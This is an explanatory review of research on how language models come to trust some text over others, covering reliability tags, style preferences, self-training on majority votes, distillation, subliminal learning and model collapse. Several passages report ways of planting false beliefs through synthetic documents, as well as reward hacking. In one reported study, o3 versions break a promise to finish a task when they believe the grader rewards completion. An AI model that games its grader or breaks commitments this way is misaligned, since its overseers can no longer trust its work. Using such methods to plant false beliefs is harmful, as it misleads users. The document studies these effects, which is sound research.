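| First | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| First | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Where did abc live? The UK |
| Second | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| Second | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

The data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each: gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The team ran the experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases. After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The paper plots this gap without listing the figures, and calls it "small but significant". The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had memorised both but used the reliable ones more.

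Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*. Ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, although the training method was not designed to do that.

The tags influenced the model even when they were imperfect guides. In one version, 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were right and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong. When asked who an alias stood for, the model followed the few false definitions with the reliable tag more than the few true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted those false definitions. In this small setting, a source's good record outweighed direct evidence against a particular claim. When half the definitions with each tag were right, the tags made no difference.

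Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. Part of that growth may come from larger models knowing more, because a model can only use "xyz is Cleopatra" if it knows something about Cleopatra. The team also found the effect in Llama 2 7B, in a tiny language model trained from scratch on number puzzles (where it was weak), and in an image classifier.

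When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger than on the other questions. But definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen before, did better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better than the new tag when they combined the two stages. Perhaps the model had mostly learned to discount the unreliable tag. If so, model-like prose would gain an advantage only where other prose had been unreliable.

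### How ordinary training could do this

One explanation concerns *gradients*. The gradient for a training example shows how to change the model's parameters to predict that example better. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for a definition and $g_q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition then changes the model's error on the question by about

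$$-\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. According to the *gradient alignment* hypothesis, the first stage makes the gradients align more closely for definitions with the reliable tag. The team measured the angles between gradients before the model had trained on the new definitions and found smaller angles for definitions with that tag, as the hypothesis predicts.

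Earlier theory suggests that training on small batches of examples favours aligned gradients, and that larger batches weaken this tendency. The effect of the tags also shrank as batches grew, and it nearly disappeared when one batch held the whole dataset. However, the models trained with large batches did worse on everything, so this doesn't establish that gradient alignment causes the effect. Developers pretrain large models with big batches, which is one reason to doubt that the effect would be as strong in those models.

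The *selective retrieval* hypothesis is that the model stores the two kinds of definition slightly differently and learns, during the first stage, to draw on the reliable kind when answering. It would then store new definitions alongside old ones with the same tag. The team looked for signs of this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts information from a model's internal activity. While the model was answering a question about an alias, the probe could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried. The model therefore probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers, though it might still search only where it stores reliable definitions. Both hypotheses could be right, since selective retrieval describes how the model produces the effect and the other hypothesis explains why training leads to it.

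### Predictive text need not be true

"Reliable" in this experiment means only that the definitions agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data. If those answers had been false, a tag on definitions that matched them would have looked just as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

The same reasoning suggests how model-like prose could gain influence, although this is an inference they did not test. Imagine 100 web pages about the sealant. All 30 model-like pages give the wrong figure of 30 years. Of the 70 human pages, 28 correctly say ten years, and the other 42 are split evenly between six other figures. A model-like page agrees with 29 of the other 99 pages, or 29%, while a human page agrees with about 15% on average. So a model-like page, though wrong, is about twice as good a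 guide to what another page will say. If this happened on many subjects, a model could learn to rely more on model-like prose in general. It might then favour such prose even on a subject with just one page of each kind.

This inference assumes that a model can distinguish model-like prose during training, which is plausible because detectors can. It also assumes that the tag effect carries over from short artificial definitions to ordinary pretraining text. The assumption most likely to fail is that model-like pages agree with other text more than human pages do. If 60 of the 70 human pages said ten years and the other ten each gave a different figure, a human page would agree with 51% of the other pages on average, and human writing would have the advantage.

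Training partly protects a model against errors that vary at random, but much less against consistent ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one generated by a program. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the wrong solutions the program could have produced. A model with no preference would give the correct solution a 50% share.

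In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% when errors were random and 48.8% when one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem. The second share was slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter. The difference also appeared in models of up to three billion parameters. When solutions using the false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at four to one it did so in 90%.

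Errors that many models share may behave like this false rule, and the scattered mistakes of human writers more like random errors. But being consistent doesn't always help an error. In a different set of problems, the correct solution had a 55.6% share even against a single false rule. Krestnikov makes no claims about the far larger models that companies deploy.

A marker can even gain influence while introducing falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on model-written documents about as many as 10,000 false facts, plus some true ones. Before each document, a tag in the prompt stated the fact that the document would treat as true. The team then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The trained model acted as if the facts were true, without mentioning the tag, in 86% of its answers,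 compared with 9% for the original model. (When the original went along with a tagged fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source.)

The tag presumably gained this influence because its contents predicted the document that followed. But the facts were in the prompt during the test, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly the model would learn from new training documents.

### Writing style in place of tags

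The style of a web page could have the same effect on a model as a reliability tag, which web pages don't carry. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,000 invented people. For each person, Llama 2 7B trained on five biographies in one style and five in another. The two sets gave conflicting birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. The team counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the facts from one style than to those from the other.

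| First style compared with second | Facts from the first style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The model still preferred the newspaper facts 64.8% of the time when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it was not just matching the style of the test. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Chatbot prose is usually formal and correctly spelled, so it might benefit from these preferences, though no more than a well-edited page written by a person would.

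Li and colleagues also found that the preferences depended on agreement with other text. They added more biographies, written in a neutral style, that supported either the novels or the newspapers. When the two had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When the added biographies supported the novels by nine to one, the model preferred the novels. A preference for model-like prose could therefore grow if such prose increasingly agreed with the rest of the training data, and shrink if developers added enough text that contradicted the errors in that prose.

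GPT-4 helped write the biographies in every style, so the experiment did not compare human writing with model writing. No published study appears to have repeated the tag experiment using human-like and model-like styles instead of tags. The first stage of such a test could make human-like definitions reliable for one group of models, model-like definitions reliable for another, and both equally reliable for a third. If the third group still learned more from new model-like definitions, the preference must have come from earlier training. Running the test on successive versions of a model would show whether that preference was growing.

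### Can models detect credible writing?

Style can affect learning in this way only if something inside the model distinguishes credible writing from other writing. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) looked for such a signal using 1,400 people's accounts of their consumer experiences, which readers had rated for trustworthiness. They trained probes on the activity of individual *attention heads*, the parts of a model that combine information from different places in a text. The best probe distinguished high-trust from low-trust accounts with 66.9% accuracy in Mistral 7B, 66.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and 61.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

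These signals are modest. Each figure is the best result from hundreds of heads, and the test set had only about 280 accounts. If half the accounts were high-trust, luck alone could bring the best of that many probes close to 60%, so the Qwen result is especially weak. The ratings also measure how trustworthy the writers seemed, not whether their accounts were true. Yeo and colleagues did not test whether the signals affect what a model learns from a text.

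Researchers know more about how models weigh evidence in a prompt. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models mostly followed the passage that was more relevant to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which make text more convincing to people, did little to help a passage and sometimes hurt it. Adding a sentence that said the passage was about the question helped substantially.

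Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was. The ratings were only weakly related to which passages the models followed when answering, so a judge's scores may poorly predict what changes a model's answers.

The models in that study are now old, and later work has found that models give more weight to sources. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given conflicting invented facts clearly preferred those from sources with a better reputation. The paper also proposes a fine-tuning method to stop repetition from changing these preferences. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models favoured recent evidence more consistently than evidence labelled as reliable. All three studies concern text in a prompt, and the same cues may have different effects in training.

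### False facts taught through synthetic documents

Research on *synthetic document fine-tuning* has used the largest models in this line of work. The method trains a model on many model-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to teach 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with 40,000 documents for each. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

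The model usually went on to use the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It also tended to defend them when another model argued against them for four turns. In a separate test with Qwen 3 32B, asking the model to reason longer and more critically made almost no difference. Blatantly false claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, were much less stable than plausible ones. The 30-year sealant would probably be easy to teach by this method, since few people or models know the right figure. But one web page would be far from enough, because teaching a false fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

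Slocum and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who made the claims. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and found no difference in how well the model learned the false facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the learning somewhat on some tests, but this also changed the documents in other ways. Stating the claim directly and making the documents agree with one another mattered much more than any of these changes or making the documents look more realistic.

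This is evidence against a strong effect of source credibility in larger models. Pretraining should already have given the model some reason to rely more on famous institutions than on unnamed sources, yet naming them had no added effect. But the experiment differs from the one with tags. Its training documents never set a credible source against a less credible one, and credibility may make little difference when 40,000 documents agree. The documents were also all model-written, so the results show that such text can teach false beliefs but don't show whether it does so better than human text.

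A model can also pass tests of belief without the belief shaping what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task) as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. They then trained the model on coding tests that it could cheat. Earlier work had found that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, and that telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable can prevent that wider misbehaviour.

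The documents did not have that protective effect. Models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that were not. Similar documents did steer later learning in the intended direction when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, an association the model did not already have. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method works poorly when it has to override an existing association. Errors on obscure subjects may therefore influence later training more than errors that contradict what a model already knows well.

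## Self-training and distillation on unchecked output

In some versions of self-training, a model selects which of its own outputs it will learn from, so premise 3 is true by design. Researchers can test premise 4 by running the cycle several times and checking whether the ratings become more biased.

### The self-training cycle

Suppose a developer has 10,000 maths questions and wants a model to improve by practising on them. One round goes like this:

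1. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch.
2. Something scores the answers.
3. The training program keeps the high-scoring answers, or gives them more weight.
4. It trains the model on them.
5. The new version of the model starts again with another batch.

A developer might run a handful of large rounds of fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning usually has hundreds of small ones. In both cases, the result depends heavily on where the scores come from.

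| Source of the score | How it works | What a confident mistake earns |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | A program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests | A low score, if the check covers the mistake |
| The model's own rating | The model grades its own answers | Probably a high score |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer among many samples counts as correct | A high score whenever the mistake is the most common answer |

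Only the model's own ratings and votes can form a trust loop, because they can change with every round of training. An outside check may be incomplete, but it stays fixed while the model changes.

### Judging can be easier than producing

The usual explanation for how a model can learn from its own answers is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, it is easier to check the factors of a large number than to find them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this difference the *generation-verification gap* and measures it as the rise in the average quality of a model's answers when they are weighted according to a judge's scores.

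A simple case shows how this works. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $a$ the chance that it accepts a right answer when grading, and $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

$$\text{share of kept answers that are right} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

If 40% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, then 67% of the accepted answers are right. Training on the accepted answers can therefore improve the model without new information from outside.

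The gap closes when $a$ equals $b$, because the kept answers are no better than the rest. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a model is equally likely to accept everything it tends to write, training on the accepted answers is the same as training on all of them. The gap also closes if the model always gives the same answer to a question, since there is nothing to choose between.

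The gap can be negative when the same mistake affects both the answer and the grade. Suppose only 5% of a model's answers give the right lifetime for the contractor's sealant, and the model accepts 20% of the right answers but 90% of the wrong ones. About 1% of the answers it keeps are then right.

### Models that reward themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a well-known early version of the cycle. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. They did this twice, using 3,964 pairs the first time and 6,942 the second.

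The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. It did not improve on maths or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that it had mainly learned to use what it already knew better. They also report that it became better at predicting how people would rank answers, so self-reward doesn't have to make a judge worse, at least over two rounds.

However, GPT-4 decided the win rates, so some of the gain could reflect a bias toward model-like text. The grading instructions also explicitly rewarded such text, with a fourth point for answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective" that were also direct, comprehensive and well organised. Even a model with no bias of its own would have favoured model-like answers by following these instructions.

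*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also describes how the writer can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses if the judge stops improving while the writer continues to train. A later method called Meta-Rewarding trains the judge as well, by having the model grade its own judgments, and is meant to limit the judge's preference for long answers. But the same model still writes the answers, judges them, and grades the judgments, so a mistake that affects all three roles could go unnoticed.

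In some methods, a preference for familiar text is the reward itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by the log of the probability that the model gives it:

$$r(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Among answers of equal length, the one with the lowest perplexity gets the highest score. This works well when the model's most probable answers are also its best, but the formula has no term to distinguish probable answers from good ones when they differ.

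A model can still learn what its grader rewards when the grader is a separate model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version either that its grader rewarded finishing the task or that it rewarded honesty. A late version broke a promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. Such a model might learn to write model-like prose if its grader favoured it, although this experiment didn't test that.

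### When scores rise and quality doesn't

A model can also judge its own work repeatedly without any training. In *self-refinement*, it criticises its answer, rewrites it, and keeps the rewrite if it gives the rewrite a higher score. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models do this for up to ten rounds. They defined self-bias as the model's score for its answer minus the true score, averaged over many answers.

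A graduate student checked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from the start and end of the process for each of three models. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation.

| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations. In one example, the original sentence described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, and GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes. After two rewrites these errors remained, but GPT-4's own score for the translation had risen from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11. By an automated measure, the models' translations did become more fluent.

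Self-bias grows partly because the process keeps a rewrite only if its score goes up, so chance overestimates accumulate. Self-bias also grew when Xu and colleagues had models choose the best of several translations. Llama 2 7B's self-bias was 8.8 points for a single translation and 20.9 for the one it rated highest out of 32. Even an unbiased judge would show this effect. If 32 translations are equally good and the judge's errors are random with a standard deviation of five points, its highest score will be about ten points too high on average.

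The result is weak evidence for premise 4 because nobody trained the models between rounds, so the way they judged answers could not change. But it does show a danger for self-training, because the highest-scoring answers tend to be the ones the judge overrates most.

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), a small study of three inexpensive models, also found that repeated self-criticism changed answers less and less. The measured change in the text per round fell by 55% between the first two rounds and rounds six and seven, while accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly. When the models received one outside check at round three, the amount of change rose by 28%. More change isn't necessarily better, since a correct answer should stay as it is.

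### Training on a majority vote

A majority vote can determine the reward without having the model judge its own answers. The training program draws many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. If mistakes are scattered among many wrong answers, the right answer can be the most common even when the model gives it less than half the time.

The vote fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.40, a particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and various other answers the rest of the time. With 32 samples, the wrong answer beats the right one in about 62% of votes, counting ties as half. With 1,000 samples, it wins about 96% of the time, so taking more samples makes the problem worse.

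*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) works out what training on such votes does. If the winning answer has probability $p$ and the model trains fully on the result of one vote, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises changes from the previous model. The table takes $e^{1/\beta}$ to be 2 and assumes that the leading answer wins every vote. It also includes a second question, which the model starts out answering correctly 55% of the time.

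| Round | First question: wrong answer | First question: right answer | Second question: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 40% | 55% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% | 71% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 87% | 10% | 91% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 98% |

The same rule makes the first answer almost always wrong and the second almost always right. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would rise from 47.5% to about 50%, while the model became almost certain of every answer, right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a reward of this kind, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

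This is close to a trust loop. After one round, the wrong answer's chance of winning a vote of 32 samples rises from 62% to about 99%, so training has strengthened the preference used to select the training data. But this preference is for one answer to one question, and doesn't show that the model has come to favour model-like writing in general.

### What happened in practice

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested vote-based training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 32 answers per question. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as before training. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy roughly matched that of a model trained on the correct answers.

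On the third and hardest set, which had about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the model's reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes a reward based on voting, because all the samples agree.

Training on majority votes can teach a model to give wrong final answers to problems it can still solve. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from science questions. A version of Qwen2.5-3B trained this way correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0.

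Shafayat and colleagues then collected the original model's votes once, before training, and used them as fixed labels. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy. The fixed labels contained the original model's mistakes, so they acted as a standing bias, but only the version whose votes changed along with the model collapsed. This comparison comes close to testing premise 4.

The choice of questions also affected the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed it considerably, and training on only the 30 problems of one competition prevented it. With those 30, the model soon gave the same answer to each problem almost every time, so there was nothing left to reward or penalise by vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports a rise followed by a fall for every method it tested that based rewards on the model's own confidence or agreement.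 The fall came sooner with some methods than with others, and training on small datasets could avoid it.

### Why wrong votes often cancel out

The two-question calculation treats each question separately, but training changes parameters that all questions share. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this sharing makes a single wrong vote much less harmful. In the models they measured, a question's own training signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from other questions in the same batch.

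In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the update from the whole batch would still make the right answer more likely on 82% of those questions. The better general habits the model learned from questions with correct majority answers outweighed the effect of the wrong labels.

Random mistakes tend to cancel out because they push the parameters in different directions. Making a batch four times as large only doubles the combined push from unrelated mistakes, but it quadruples any push that goes the same way on every question. Wilson and colleagues tested this by changing the rewards for the same set of answers and comparing each update with the one from correct labels. On their scale, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, though estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

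| How the rewards were assigned | Share of rewards that were wrong | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped according to length | 31% | −0.13 |
| A separate model trained to score answers | not applicable | 0.98 |

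When the same share of rewards was wrong, random errors did not damage the direction of training, but errors that followed a rule nearly destroyed it. This matters for trust loops because a bias toward a certain style is an error that recurs on every question. The separate scoring model had such biases, but its score of 0.98 suggests that they did little harm on these maths problems. They might do more harm where style is a worse guide to quality.

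Wrong votes still limited improvement over a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of label. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, the majority answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on correct labels. Doubling the batch size didn't close a similar gap earlier in training, so random error in individual updates can't fully explain the difference.

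The run may also have been too short to show a collapse. It covered 5,120 questions (20 steps of 256), while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. This comparison is rough because the models and settings differed. Wilson and colleagues did find that mistakes from different steps had begun to add up slightly faster than random ones would.

They also partly disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about fixed labels. They found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but contributed much less to the correct update. Fixed labels may therefore make training safer but limit how much the model can learn.

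### Code models that review their own code

Programming is a good test of self-rating because running the code shows whether the model is right. Song and colleagues put four small code models through five rounds of fine-tuning on their own programs. In each round, the new training set contained 5,000 programs that had passed one of several filters. One filter checked only that a program compiled, meaning it was valid Python. Another kept the 25% of programs with the lowest perplexity, and another kept the 25% that the model most strongly rated "good" rather than "bad".

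The table gives the share of attempts that passed all the tests in HumanEval+, a set of Python problems.

| Model | Before | No filter | Compiles | Low perplexity | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

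Every model got much worse with every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs outside checks, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. On one of the two main sets of problems, filtering by the model's own rating worked best for three of the four models. It didn't work best for any model on the other set, MBPP+, where two models finished with their highest scores when trained without a filter.

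The outside checks were also weak, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile filter raised the share of training programs that ran successfully from 33.4% to 89.8%, but the model still lost most of its ability. Filtering by the model's own rating left the share at 32.0%, so the rating did not help find code that ran. A filter that tested programs for correct output would be a fairer comparison.

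The filters differed in strictness too. The self-rating filters kept the best 5,000 of 20,000 programs, whereas about 90% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed the compile check. The stricter selection may partly explain why self-rating did relatively well on HumanEval+.

Song and colleagues also report that the model's ratings of its own programs rose as their quality fell, which would be important evidence for premise 4. But the filter was designed to accept the top 25% in every round, and their round-by-round tables don't include the ratings. Even if the ratings did rise, that wouldn't show a growing bias unless every version of the model rated the same programs. The clearest finding is that repeated training on poorly checked code damages small models, whether or not the models chose the code themselves.

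### How a student inherits a teacher's errors

In distillation, let $q(y)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$, and $p(y)$ the student's probability. Training tries to minimise

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. The truth doesn't appear in this formula. If the teacher says that the sealant lasts 30 years in 90% of its answers, a perfect student will too. A developer who keeps only the teacher's most common answer will make the student more certain than the teacher was.

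As with majority votes, scattered errors are less of a problem. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are all different, a student that always gives its most likely answer could be more accurate than the teacher.

A student can also learn a teacher's preferences. The small classifiers that filter web pages do this by design, but a student trained only on a teacher's answers might acquire similar preferences indirectly. Training makes the teacher's style more familiar to the student, and several of the judge experiments suggest that models give higher ratings to familiar text. If students do acquire preferences this way, that would support premise 4.

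Xu and colleagues left open whether distilled models are more biased than the originals. To test this directly, researchers could have the student model rate the same pairs of equally accurate texts before and after distillation. If its preference for the teacher's style grew, and that of a second student trained on human text did not, distillation would be the likely cause.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

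A teacher model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues called *subliminal learning* in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on those numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal afterwards.

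Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and demonstrated it in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same base model, so the numbers probably don't contain a hidden message that any model could read.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change $\delta$, which includes its love of cats. Let $J_x$ describe how a model's output on a number sequence $x$ responds to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about $J_x\delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

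$$\Delta = \eta\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, even though $x$ is only a list of numbers, but this doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up any particular trait. If the two models started from different parameters, they would have no small shared difference for training to reduce.

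In self-training, the teacher and student always share a base because they are successive versions of one model. A bias towards model-like text could in principle pass between them this way, and a filter for mistakes or biased statements would have nothing to remove. But liking cats is a simple trait that the researchers added on purpose, and a bias towards model-like text might not transfer as easily.

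The effect may also depend on how developers fine-tune the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it results from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. If so, traits may be much less likely to spread this way when developers train all of a model's parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether this explains the results for the GPT models.

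## What repeated training on model output does to errors

An error can spread from one model to the next even if no model favors any kind of writing. Random copying can lose the only page with the right answer, and a model with little evidence tends to default to whatever it already favored. Both can happen whenever models train on model output, so only damage beyond what these effects cause is evidence of a trust loop.

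### Losing a correction by chance

Drift, the random effect of repeated copying, can remove a correction in a single round. Suppose one page in 1,000 about sealants gives the correct figure, and a new model trains only on 2,000 pages that an earlier model wrote. Even if the earlier model reproduces every claim at its original rate, the chance that none of the new pages has the correct figure is $0.999^{2000}$, about 14%. Riis shows that in the simplest case drift follows the same equations as genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a finite population.

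If the copying continues for long enough, drift leaves one claim on every page. Each claim's chance of being that one equals its share of pages at the start, whether it is true or false. A false figure that starts on 31% of pages therefore has a 31% chance of ending up on all of them.

When two competing claims are both common, drift takes a very long time to eliminate one of them. Riis's equations imply that the chance of two random pages disagreeing falls by a fraction $1/M$ in each round of full replacement, where $M$ is the number of new pages. With 2,000 new pages per round, halving that chance would take about 1,400 rounds. In a large collection, drift is therefore much more likely to erase rare facts than to settle disputes between common claims.

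### The model collapse experiments

The best-known study of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and the next model trained on those continuations. The team repeated this for nine generations.

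The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. Later models trained without any of the original text did worse by 20 to 28 points. In one example, the ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round of training kept a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

Chance is only one cause of such fast damage. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a model may also be too simple to represent its data, or training may fail to find the best fit. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unlikely text in every round. Their experiment therefore combined random drift with a constant bias towards probable text. Later models mostly wrote text to which the original model assigned a higher probability. They also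 wrote some that the original would never have produced, so collapse can add errors as well as remove facts.

A mathematical result from the same study shows how a model can become more certain and less accurate together. Suppose that a model estimates a sealant's average life from $n$ test results with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. It generates $n$ new results from its estimate, fits them, and repeats. After $t$ rounds, the expected squared error of its average is

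$$\frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

If each round uses 20 results and the standard deviation starts at two years, the typical error in the average grows from 0.45 years after one round to two years after 20, while the standard deviation of the generated results usually shrinks to about 1.2 years. The model's answers then span a narrower range around a less accurate average, even though no step selected some answers over others.

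### Keeping the old data

Whether errors grow over repeated training depends heavily on whether the old data is thrown away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell.

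Later models in the second group had more training data, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. When the team trained models on equally large collections made up only of generated stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple linear model explains the pattern. Each round of fitting adds some random error. When new data fully replaces the old, all of that error passes to the next round, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When all the data accumulates, round $i$ adds only about $1/i^2$ as much error as the first round, and the sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65. The table gives the approximate total error, with the first round's error set to 1.

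| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated data | 10 | 100 |
| Only generated data, but more each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All earlier data, including the original | at most 1.5 | at most 1.6 |

Accumulation limits new errors but doesn't correct errors in the original data. The children's stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data was model-written too. Accumulation also preserved common features better than rare ones. In a test with pictures of faces, later models kept major differences such as gender but no longer seemed to draw glasses.

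*Collapse or Thrive* also found that collapse can be contained by the way developers use their data, in experiments that included fine-tuning language models.

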